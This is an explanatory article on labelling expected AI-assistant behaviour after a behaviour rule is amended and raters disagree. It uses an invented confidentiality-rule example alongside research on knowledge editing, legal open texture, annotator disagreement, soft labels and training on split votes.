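# Labelling expected behaviour after a rule change when people disagree about what the new rule implies

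## What makes the right answer uncertain after a rule is amended?

Companies that build AI systems write rules for how those systems should behave, and occasionally amend them, for example by adding an exception or replacing a vague term with a narrower one. To check whether a system follows the amended rule, testers need an expected answer for every situation in the test. The answer is rarely in doubt for the situation that prompted the amendment, because the drafters had it in mind. But they never considered most other situations, and in those, informed people can disagree about what the same wording requires.

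Here, an *amended rule* is a written rule whose text someone has changed. The old and new texts are its *versions*. A *case* is a specific situation to which people apply the rule.

An invented example will serve throughout. An AI assistant works under the rule that it must not pass on what a user has told it. Its developer then adds the words "unless this is needed to prevent serious harm to someone". Four requests reach the assistant:

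- (A) An emergency dispatcher asks for the address of a user who reports an overdose.
- (B) A bus company asks whether a driver has mentioned drinking before shifts.
- (C) A worried sister asks where the user is staying.
- (D) A marketing firm asks for his address.

Dispatchers, bus companies, sisters and marketing firms do not appear in the amendment, but a tester still has to write down what the assistant should now do in each case involving them.

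### Deducing the answer

The tidiest method would be to deduce the four answers from the changed text. Machine learning has a worked-out version of this, the *ripple-effect test*, which checks whether an edit to a model also changes what follows from that edit and leaves the rest alone. It comes from *knowledge editing*, which tries to correct a single fact in a language model without retraining the whole model. Researchers using the standard benchmarks for such edits checked whether the model gave the new fact under several phrasings and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same.

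In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that changing one fact should change others that depend on it. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They write a fact as a triple (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit δ as the replacement of (e, r, o) by (e, r, o\*). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete so that its knowledge matches the world after the edit. R(δ) is large for an edit that moves Rome to France, since the country of the Colosseum and the language of Rome also change, but small for one that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

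That last edit, which makes one Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, illustrates their six criteria:

- *Logical generalization*: Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling, because the relation is symmetric.
- *Compositionality I*: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- *Compositionality II*: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe, since Prince founded it.
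- *Subject aliasing*: "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too.
- *Preservation*: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- *Relation specificity*: Prince's mother is who she was before.

The expected answers come out of a database and a set of hand-written rules. The database is Wikidata, a public store of triples. For each of 54 relations the team listed which other relations depend on it, and wrote a logical rule for computing the new value. A program then looked up to two steps away from the edited fact and produced roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit, each with its answer. The editing methods of the time did badly, with average accuracies between 38 and 66 per cent. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. The models were GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries, so the scores are history by now. The design of the test has lasted longer.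 *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists among its references a method, ChainEdit, that propagates edits along chains of logical rules. (The term has drifted a little. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it mainly for unwanted side effects of an edit, where the original sense covers the changes one does want.)

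Even when the edit is to a fact, someone has to decide what follows from it. In the list above, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling. But under the sample rule that Cohen and colleagues print for the sibling relation, a person has the same mother as their sibling, so this edit would give Prince Carminowe's mother. Either treatment is defensible, because half-siblings exist, but they give different expected answers. The team checked 200 random questions by hand and found them all sound, but this meant only that the types matched (no city was anybody's sibling), which would not catch a doubtful inference. They also concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts further from the edit should change.

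### Open texture

For the confidentiality rule, deduction shows only that the assistant may disclose if disclosure is "needed to prevent serious harm to someone". To apply this to the bus driver, a tester must first decide whether drinking before a shift threatens serious harm, and whether telling the company is "needed" when the company could put a breathalyser at the depot gate. These decisions depend on how the tester interprets the rule's words, and can't be looked up in a source like Wikidata.

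Parts of the factual test seem to carry over, though this is an extrapolation, since Cohen and colleagues tested only facts. By analogy with subject aliasing, the dispatcher should get the same answer if the test calls her an emergency call handler. Preservation suggests that the marketing firm should still get nothing. If the assistant also has a duty not to lie to users, relation specificity suggests that this duty is unchanged. Logical generalization and the two compositionality criteria don't carry over, because they can be checked only if someone has written down beforehand what the new wording entails.

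Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that people could not use a general word to communicate a rule unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which he called the core. Around the core is a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances and lack others. He argued that applying the rule to these cases cannot be a matter of deduction, because logic shows only what follows from a given interpretation of a term and "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". A person has to choose the interpretation and take responsibility for it.

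He did not think the choice was arbitrary. A decision that an airplane is not a vehicle under the rule can be rational without being logically conclusive, and some idea of what the law ought to be makes it sound. This matters for testers because two raters who disagree about a case in the penumbra may both have read the rule properly and have good reasons for their answers.

The underlying feature of language is usually called *open texture*. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term for the permanent possibility of vagueness in statements about the world, and Hart applied it to legal rules. Better drafting shrinks the penumbra but can't eliminate it, because cases keep arising that no drafter foresaw. "Serious harm" is probably harder to apply than "vehicle". People can point at a vehicle, but harm comes in degrees and often lies in the future, and calling it serious is already an evaluation.

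Lon Fuller thought that even cases at the core of a rule can be disputed. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his reply to Hart, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but he argued that one cannot tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. The same argument applies to case A, which looks like the core of the new exception. A rater who thinks confidentiality exists so that people in trouble will speak freely might worry that users will stop reporting overdoses once they know a dispatcher can get their address. Most people would still disclose the address, and I would guess few testers need to be told to, but not everyone is likely to agree.

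Testers can also overestimate how uncertain an amended rule is. Hart aimed his example at the American legal realists, who he thought overestimated the uncertainty of law because they focused on difficult appellate cases. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, openly admitted that litigated cases are a skewed sample of all disputes. If testers fill a test set with puzzles, any amendment will look very vague, so easy cases such as A and D belong in the set too.

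### Choosing the answer

When the right answer cannot be deduced, a test designer can pick one, as recent work on editing models' moral judgements has done. None of that work concerns a written rule whose text changes, but it is the closest published work to this problem.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains over 1,200 edits to moral judgements, written by GPT-4 and spread over four ethical theories. Each edit replaces the conventional judgement of an action with a single unconventional one, so that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The replacements are deliberately unlikely, to make the editing hard. The tests consist of ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb phrase, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other actions, where the old judgement should remain. On GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, an editing method called ROME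 installed the new judgement almost every time but scored only 0.27 out of 1 when the action was reworded. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, scored 0.86.

The benchmark covers rewording and, to some extent, side effects. It hardly covers what the new judgement implies for other actions, except in the neighbourhood prompts, where the expected answer can be disputed. One sample edit changes stealing from a store from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". Its neighbourhood prompts include embezzlement, tax evasion and illegal downloading, all of which are supposed to remain "criminal activity". But someone who now sees shoplifting as social rebellion might well see illegal downloading the same way. GPT-4 set the expected answer when it generated the prompt. Ripa and Davies suggest that crowd-sourcing could validate and refine the judgements.

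The change in Ji (2026), *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, is closer to an amended rule because it comes with a condition. A community group can run one of two workshops and has promised to run the one that would help fewer people. The model gives each workshop the score n + w, where n is the number of people it helps and w is the weight of any commitment to run it. Training had produced weights of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, so the workshop with the commitment won every test comparison in which the model read the numbers correctly. Ji reset the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. The model should now choose the other workshop over an ordinary promise if it helps at least three more people, and over a formal pledge if it helps at least five more.

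Each case then has one target answer, set by arithmetic, and Ji scores what should change separately from what should stay. A case counts only if the model picks the same workshop in both orderings of the options. The edited model switched in all the ordinary-promise cases where it should have, and in 83.3 per cent of the formal-pledge ones. It kept small-gap commitments as often as before the edit (91.7 per cent for promises, 100 per cent for pledges). A cruder edit, which made the model always choose the larger group, did equally well on the switches but kept none of the small-gap ordinary promises, a failure that a test of the switches alone would have missed.

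Even this rule, which is entirely numerical, doesn't settle every case. When a formal pledge conflicts with an ordinary promise that helps two more people, the scores tie, and the program chose whichever option came first.

Ji treats the thresholds as experimental targets and does not claim they are morally correct, which is reasonable for testing whether an edit can move a threshold. But a drafter would be more likely to write "unless the benefit is much greater". People would disagree about whether three extra people make the benefit much greater, and the design has no way to record that disagreement.

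*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) assigns a single "good action" to each of 101 dilemmas that it classes as highly ambiguous. In one, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's suffering. The benchmark labels refusing as the good action and performing euthanasia as the bad one. Unedited models score lower on the ambiguous dilemmas than on simpler scenarios, and the paper concludes that the dilemmas are harder for the models. That may be right, but a model would also lose points by choosing the action preferred by people who reject the label, and with one answer per case nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

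### Asking a panel

The remaining option is to ask people and keep what they answer. A *rater* is a person or model that judges what a rule implies for a case. A *panel* is the set of raters who judge the same cases. Suppose, still inventing, that a panel of twenty reads both versions of the confidentiality rule and judges whether each version permits disclosure:

| Case | "Permitted", old version | "Permitted", new version | Kind of case |
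|---|---|---|---|
| A: dispatcher, overdose | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | clearly changed |
| B: bus company, drinking | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | contested |
| C: worried sister | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | contested |
| D: marketing firm | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | clearly unchanged |

Testers can record these votes as a hard label or a soft label. A *hard label* is the single answer they record as correct for a case. A *soft label* is a probability distribution giving the share of the panel that chose each answer. For the bus company under the new version, the hard label by majority vote is "permitted", and the soft label is 0.55 "permitted" and 0.45 "not permitted".

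A *contested case* is one on which competent raters who have read the same rule and the same facts still differ. Hard labels hide the disagreement in both contested cases here, showing a full change in one and no change in the other. The bus company's label flips from "not permitted" to "permitted", as the dispatcher's does, although a single rater's change of mind would have produced a tie. The sister's label stays at "not permitted", as the marketing firm's does, although five more raters than before would now tell her where the user is. A model that refuses the bus company would fail a test built on hard labels, even though nine of the twenty raters would also refuse.

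Raters did not fully agree even on the clear cases. Two let the dispatcher have the address under the old version, which had no exception, and one refused it under the new. Perhaps they misread something, or perhaps they thought the rule's purpose outweighed its wording, as Fuller did with the truck. The counts alone don't show which. They are also invented, so they aren't evidence of how common contested cases are, though researchers have measured real disagreement over published AI principles. A tester can reasonably write an ordinary ripple-effect test with one right answer for the dispatcher and the marketing firm, but for the bus company and the sister, the tester first needs to know why the raters disagreed.

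## Why do raters disagree about what the same rule requires?

Under the amended confidentiality rule, eleven of the twenty invented raters would let the assistant tell the bus company about the driver's drinking, and nine would not. Suppose the testers ask the nine for their reasons. One was using the old version of the rule. Two say the answer depends on what the driver said. One took "permitted" to mean "advisable". Three argue that telling the company isn't "needed", since the company can test its own drivers. The last two think the danger to passengers is too remote to justify a man losing his job.

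The soft label counts nine identical refusals, but each reason calls for a different response from the testers:

| Source of disagreement | Refusals in case B | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's mistake | 1 (wrong version) | Show the rater the answer again later and see whether they stand by it |
| Missing facts | 2 (what did he say?) | Add the fact and ask again |
| Unclear instructions | 1 ("permitted") | Reword the question, leave the rule and the case alone, and ask again |
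| Unclear rule | 3 ("needed") | Ask which words the rater relied on, fix their meaning for the sake of argument, and ask again |
| Different values | 2 (job against risk) | Settle the facts and the wording, and see whether the split survives |

This list divides the sources of disagreement more finely than usual. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) use three sources (ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and the behaviour of raters) and warn that no established method tells them apart. They study *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most labelling projects use one document as both instructions and rule. Here it helps to separate them, because testers can rewrite their own instructions but not the developer's rule. The tests in the table draw on several studies, none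 of which used an amended AI rule, so applying them to case B is an extrapolation.

To sort refusals like this, testers need more than a yes or no from each rater. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually keep no record of which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it with every label. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected such a record from models rather than people. They gave the models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules, and asked for a verdict on each post along with the passages that supported it. When two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached the same verdict, they mostly cited the same rules (the rank correlation between their citation counts was 0.82). When their verdicts differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma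 called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. A model or a person may cite a rule that did not produce the verdict. Still, the confidentiality rule is also a prohibition with an exception, and it would be useful to know which of the two each rater had in mind.

### Applying the rule or giving one's own view

Testers also have to decide whether to ask raters for their own view or to have them apply one view set out in guidelines, whatever they think of it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first *descriptive* labelling and the second *prescriptive* labelling. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

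The researchers randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the full guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The tweets that divided the control group did not differ systematically from those that divided the raters who gave their personal views.

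That control group's result is a concern for anyone who tests an amended rule. The confidentiality rule, including its exception, is about twenty words long, which is much closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines. (For comparison, Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and over 26,000 in Meta's.) If the hate speech result carries over, raters who apply a rule this short will largely rely on their own views without being asked to.

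Testers should still set the prescriptive task, because they want to know what the amendment implies, and a rater who dislikes the exception can still say what it permits. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive task as a call to action, since either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. But they concede that guidelines always have gaps, where raters must use personal judgement. Contested cases tend to fall into these gaps (Hart's penumbra), so the last two rows of the table overlap.

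It can help to ask raters a separate question about what the assistant should do if there were no rule. If a rater's reading of "needed" matches their own preference in case after case, their values are probably influencing that reading.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Even in a prescriptive task, testers can choose what to ask raters. They could ask outright whether the rule permits disclosure, or they could break the exception into parts (is there a risk of serious harm, would disclosure prevent it, is there another way?) and compute the verdict from the answers. The second method looks more objective, and logically both should give the same verdict.

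Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people whether an item violates a rule gives different results from asking them whether it has the features the rule prohibits. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people per condition judged each of 2,000 images or comments. People in the feature condition said which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if there was at least one. People in the rule condition read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

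People found fewer violations when they judged the violation directly than when they judged features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of individual comments and 37.8 per cent of individual meals. Among meals on which raters in the feature condition disagreed, 63.3 per cent showed a significant difference between conditions.

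The gap remained in a third condition, in which people judged the features knowing what they were for. The extra context people had in the rule condition therefore does not seem to fully explain the gap, even though "high skin exposure" means one thing at the office and another on a night out. It made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict or the reasons first. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone, which a wrong description of a photograph would not.

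The gap carried over to the models the researchers trained. Classifiers trained on the feature labels flagged too many violations, and lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels had been corrupted or 50 to 95 per cent of the data thrown away. On the comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model gained 2.1 per cent. The raters all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the codes were deliberately simple, so the size of the gap may differ for other rules.

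The direction is also hard to predict for case B. In all four codes, finding a feature counted against the item being judged. Under the confidentiality rule, however, finding serious harm excuses a disclosure, so raters might give the benefit of the doubt to either the assistant or the driver. Testers can avoid the problem by asking for the verdict in the form they will use, then collecting the factual answers as reasons. They should also ask every rater the same question, because the instructions alone could split the panel if some raters think they are describing the driver's situation and others think they are authorising a disclosure.

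### Unsure raters and divided panels

A vote of eleven to nine could come from twenty raters who were all unsure or from two confident groups who disagreed. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish these cases by asking each rater for a range on a scale that covers every rating they would accept, instead of a single point.

Their ambiguity score for an item is the average width of the raters' ranges. To score disagreement, they take the share of one rater's range that a second rater's range covers, and subtract the share they would expect if the second range were placed at random. On a scale of length 1, that expected share is the width of the second range. They sum this over all the other raters, average over the panel and reverse the sign, so a higher score means more disagreement.

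Suppose raters place case B on a scale from 0 (clearly not permitted) to 1 (clearly permitted). Two hesitant raters who answer with the ranges 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9 have an ambiguity score of 0.7 and a disagreement score of about −0.18. Two confident raters who disagree, answering 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1, have an ambiguity score of 0.2 and a disagreement score of 0.2.

Items that score high for ambiguity get more context. For items that score high for disagreement, a fresh group discusses the case and writes a general guideline, which then goes into the instructions. Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 pairs of words that people rated for relatedness and 50 Wikipedia comments that they rated for toxicity. The added context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment that the writer was replying to. This context cut ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent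 for comments among the most ambiguous tenth of items. The new guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2 per cent for word pairs and 11.2 per cent for comments among the most disputed tenth.

But a tenth of 50 items is only five. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, so the remedy may not have caused all of the drop. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem lowered both averages for the items that received a remedy, but the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers included the untreated items. Giving context to every item raised disagreement by 2.1 per cent for words and 3.5 per cent for comments. Some raters may have agreed without context only because they knew too little to disagree.

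So the evidence for the remedies is modest, but the distinction costs little to record. For a yes-or-no verdict, testers could let raters mark both answers as defensible. The two who asked what the driver had said would probably do so, and the testers would know to look for a missing fact. (A new guideline about "needed" would amount to a further amendment, which is up to the developer.)

The facts added to the case description should be ones that the assistant would have. It can know from the conversation that the driver mentioned four beers and a shift starting in an hour, but it probably can't know whether the depot has a breathalyser. If the description includes that too, the raters are judging an easier situation than the one the assistant will face.

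### Letting raters take an answer back

A mistaken refusal looks just like a sincere minority view. One check is to give the same rater the same case twice. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use repeated answers to separate momentary slips from a rater's stable tendencies and from the difficulty of the item. But asking twice doesn't catch stable mistakes. In one of their examples, a rater without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false both times. The rater with the old version of the confidentiality rule would also give the same wrong answer twice, unless they stopped using that version in between.

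In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference and explain each label in one sentence. Raters could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, each rater saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

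One text said that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the raters had to judge the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater labelled this a contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. On second reading, the same rater rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted the explanation, so a majority vote would have kept a label that the rater who gave it no longer supported.

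On a second look, raters stood by 88.6 per cent of their own explanations. Removing the errors eliminated 129 of the 878 distinct labels and raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Much of the variation remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair. Keeping only the explanations that most of a rater's colleagues accepted raised alpha to 0.69, but part of that rise is automatic, since deleting whatever the majority rejects raises agreement whether or not it was mistaken. For an amended rule, asking raters to recheck their own explanations is the safer test, because eleven raters cannot then discard the explanations of the other nine.

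Raters see each other's reasons before they reconsider, so a withdrawn answer may reflect persuasion or conformity instead of a slip. Hiding the names helps somewhat. The rate of withdrawals won't carry over to other tasks, since the researchers drew their pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement, and the four raters were computational linguistics students and one of the researchers. Each rater also spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

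Skipping the second round also has a drawback. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in predicting human disagreement that used only the first-round VariErr labels. The contest therefore rewarded systems in part for predicting answers that the raters had since rejected.

### When the raters agree

*Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026) looked for labelling mistakes where raters agreed as well as where they differed. Two native speakers sorted 1,000 posts containing an Arabic word for anxiety or worry into six categories, including personal emotion, political concern, humour and one for posts that fitted nowhere else. They agreed on 511. One author then reviewed every post against the same guidelines and proposed a label, a second author checked it, and they settled their differences by consensus. The review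 changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5 per cent).

Unclear instructions explain much of this result, so it is not an error rate. Ninety-six of the changes came from the residual category, and 57 of those posts moved to political concern. The guidelines had mentioned news reports under both headings. The raters had also used the residual category heavily, one for 380 posts and the other for 296, and would have agreed on about 112 of them by chance. Outside that category, the review changed 24 of 322 agreed labels, about 7 per cent, and the researchers cannot tell whether those were mistakes or different readings.

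The reviewed labels may be wrong too. The reviewers had seen the original answers, and the same two people reviewed everything. When another rater labelled 200 of the posts using only the written guidelines, just 60.5 per cent of the answers matched the reviewed labels. Still, the study shows that two raters can independently agree on an answer that a closer reading of the guidelines would overturn. Reviewing the agreed labels also raised a language model's measured accuracy from 73.1 to 79.8 per cent, even though its predictions hadn't changed.

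Under the confidentiality rule, "not permitted" acts something like a residual category, because a rater who stops reading before "unless" will give that answer in every case. All twenty raters correctly answer "not permitted" for the marketing firm, but the count would be the same if half of them had never noticed the exception. Testers should therefore ask raters for their reasons in the easy cases too.

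Testers should therefore correct mistakes, supply missing facts and keep the disagreements that remain. They need to fix unclear instructions first, or the raters will be answering different questions. In case B, the rater with the old version and the one who misread "permitted" both switch to "permitted" when the testers ask again. The two who wanted facts also switch once the description mentions the four beers and the shift. One of the original eleven had mistaken the bus company for the police, and switches the other way. The vote is now fourteen to six for "permitted". The six have read the right rule, know what the assistant knows and can say which words they rely on, so their refusals stay in the record.

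## How should a split judgement be recorded?

The corrected vote in case B is fourteen to six, but the panel has answered the other three cases only once. A fair comparison therefore has to start from the first count in case B too, which was eleven to nine for "permitted". Testers can write down that count in four ways:

| Record | Case B, new version | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "permitted" | the nine refusals |
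| Soft label | 0.55 "permitted", 0.45 "not permitted" | who gave which answer, and how many people voted |
| Set of acceptable answers | {"permitted", "not permitted"} | how many raters gave each answer |
| Individual answers | rater 1 "permitted", rater 2 "not permitted", and so on to rater 20 | none of the votes |

The majority label is the hard label that most of the panel chose, and sometimes there isn't one. Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, print an exchange with a chatbot that two raters found abusive and two did not. They broke ties at random, and this exchange was labelled "abusive". Majority labels can also contradict each other. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two posts containing the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them. This can happen even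 within a single panel. Suppose thirteen of the twenty think the driver is a serious danger and thirteen think that telling the company is needed, but only seven think both. Most of the panel then refuses disclosure, even though each half of the exception has majority support.

The set has the opposite weakness, because one dissenter is enough to add an answer. Cases A, B and C all get the same set, although the votes were 19, 11 and 6 out of 20. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) measured the share of available labels that at least one rater had chosen in four content moderation datasets. With five or six raters per item, the average was between 35 and 58 per cent. With 32 raters it was 92 per cent, so a larger panel makes the set less informative. It is better to build the set from the answers that raters mark as defensible than to require a minimum number of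 votes, because any minimum is arbitrary.

Testers can compute the other three records from the individual answers, but they can't recover the individual answers from any of the others. Researchers call the practice of keeping each rater's answer linked to that rater *perspectivist annotation*. (The broader term is perspectivism, which Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, use for machine learning that tries to model the raters' differing views.)

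### How large is the split?

Two formulas turn a soft label into a single number. *Shannon entropy* is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the panel that gave answer k. An answer that nobody gave adds 0 to the sum. In case B, H = −0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 log₂ 0.45 = 0.47 + 0.52 = 0.99 bits. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 bits for a unanimous panel to 1 bit for an even split.

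The other formula starts from the variance of the votes, p(1−p), where p is the share that answered "permitted". Davani and colleagues use this variance to measure disagreement. It can't exceed 0.25, so multiplying by four gives a *normalised disagreement score*, 4p(1−p), between 0 and 1. The score is also twice the chance that two votes drawn at random, with replacement, differ.

| Case, new version | Share "permitted" | Entropy (bits) | 4p(1−p) |
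|---|---|---|---|
| A: dispatcher | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| B: bus company | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C: worried sister | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| D: marketing firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures rank the cases identically, but entropy is more sensitive to a lone dissenter, who may have misread something. However, entropy still works with three or more answers, where its maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers.

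Neither the entropy nor the score shows which answer most raters chose. After the corrections in case B, fourteen raters would allow disclosure and six would not, which gives an entropy of 0.88 and a score of 0.84. The figures are the same for the sister, where six would allow it and fourteen would not. Testers should therefore keep the votes next to the score.

### Two panels with the same soft label

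Suppose the testers show case B to two panels of twenty raters, and repeat the exercise a month later. In the first panel, the same eleven raters answer "permitted" both times and the same nine answer "not permitted". In the second, every rater is unsure and has a 55 per cent chance of answering "permitted" each time. The soft label will be around 0.55 for both panels in both rounds, but about ten raters in the second panel will have changed their answer.

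Raters in the first panel hold two stable readings of the rule, so the developer can ask each side for its argument and choose between them. The second panel has no settled reading to choose. The testers can tell the panels apart only if they know which rater gave which answer in each round.

Leonardelli and colleagues describe a real dataset with the stable kind of split, in which six people judged 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and three formed a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants found hate and the control group found none. The soft label for each of those tweets is half and half, which six people guessing would also often produce.

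Linked answers also help the testers correct mistakes. The rater who used the old version of the rule in case B probably used it for the other three cases as well. With individual records, the testers can find those answers and ask the rater again. The same person may have cast the single vote against the dispatcher. With only soft labels, the testers would know that some of their shares were slightly wrong but not which ones.

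### What to ask besides the verdict

The reasons that helped sort the nine refusals in case B are worth keeping for the next amendment. If the developer replaces "needed" with "helpful", the testers can start with the three raters who relied on "needed".

Raters' confidence is also worth recording, particularly when the panel is small. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes an image-labelling project in which raters gave probabilities over several categories instead of picking one. The aim was to build a soft label from fewer people. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses raters' stated confidence for the same purpose.

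Averaging a panel's probabilities can give a different result from counting its votes. If eleven panel members would allow disclosure and are each 60 per cent sure, and nine would refuse and are each 95 per cent sure, the average probability of "permitted" is 0.35, although most of the panel voted for it. Confident people aren't necessarily right, so testers should store votes and confidence separately and decide later whether to combine them.

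Testers should also offer three options for the verdict itself: forbidden, permitted but not required, and required. The exception lifts a prohibition but doesn't require the assistant to tell anyone anything. A test that fails a model for refusing the dispatcher therefore treats "permitted" as "required", because a model that refuses when disclosure is only permitted has still complied.

This can change which cases look contested. Suppose that of the nineteen raters who would let the dispatcher have the address, thirteen think the assistant must give it and six think it may. The entropy for case A rises from 0.29 to 1.14 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Nearly all the raters agree that the assistant is allowed to disclose the address, but they disagree about whether it has to, and a test that penalises refusal depends on whether it has to.

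### How the argument for keeping disagreement developed

Researchers long treated disagreement between raters as noise. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates one true label per item along with each rater's reliability, and majority voting is a cruder way to choose a single label. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people disagree even about tasks that look objective, such as tagging parts of speech, and surveys ways to train models without assuming one correct interpretation.

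Davani and colleagues then showed that a model can learn to predict each rater's labels separately with little extra training time (22 minutes instead of 20). They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Their best model had a shared core and a separate output for each rater. The majority vote among its predictions matched the real majority somewhat better than a model trained on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3 on F1, which combines precision and recall). The spread of its predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. On a second dataset, about emotions, the advantage in predicting the majority was much less clear, partly because many raters had labelled too few items for the model to learn from.

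The usual term for this subject, "human label variation", comes from Plank (2022), *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and she treats errors such as attention slips as separate from both. She urges projects to release each rater's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, and also recommends uncertainty flags and written reasons.

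Her argument only partly applies to amended rules. Two people can both be right about what offends them, but the assistant either tells the bus company or doesn't, and the developer can settle the matter by rewriting the rule. Someone who believes every rule has one correct reading could still want the individual answers, because they show the drafter which words people interpret differently.

### Training on split votes

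A developer might also train on the panel's votes, for example to build a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether behaviour complies with a rule. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 ways of training on such votes, using six datasets. The models tested were small language models of around 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the dataset closest to rule interpretation, practising lawyers sorted 11,000 descriptions of legal problems into 33 areas of law and agreed only modestly.

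Two of the simplest methods, training on the soft label and *repeated labelling*, did best. Repeated labelling enters every vote as a separate training example, so case B would appear eleven times with "permitted" and nine times with "not permitted". Each of the two methods beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric, and most of the exceptions involved metrics based only on the top answer. More complex methods generally did worse, including one that weights examples by how well their raters agree with the majority and one that models each rater separately. Training once on each answer that anybody gave, which resembles the set record, ranked near the bottom.

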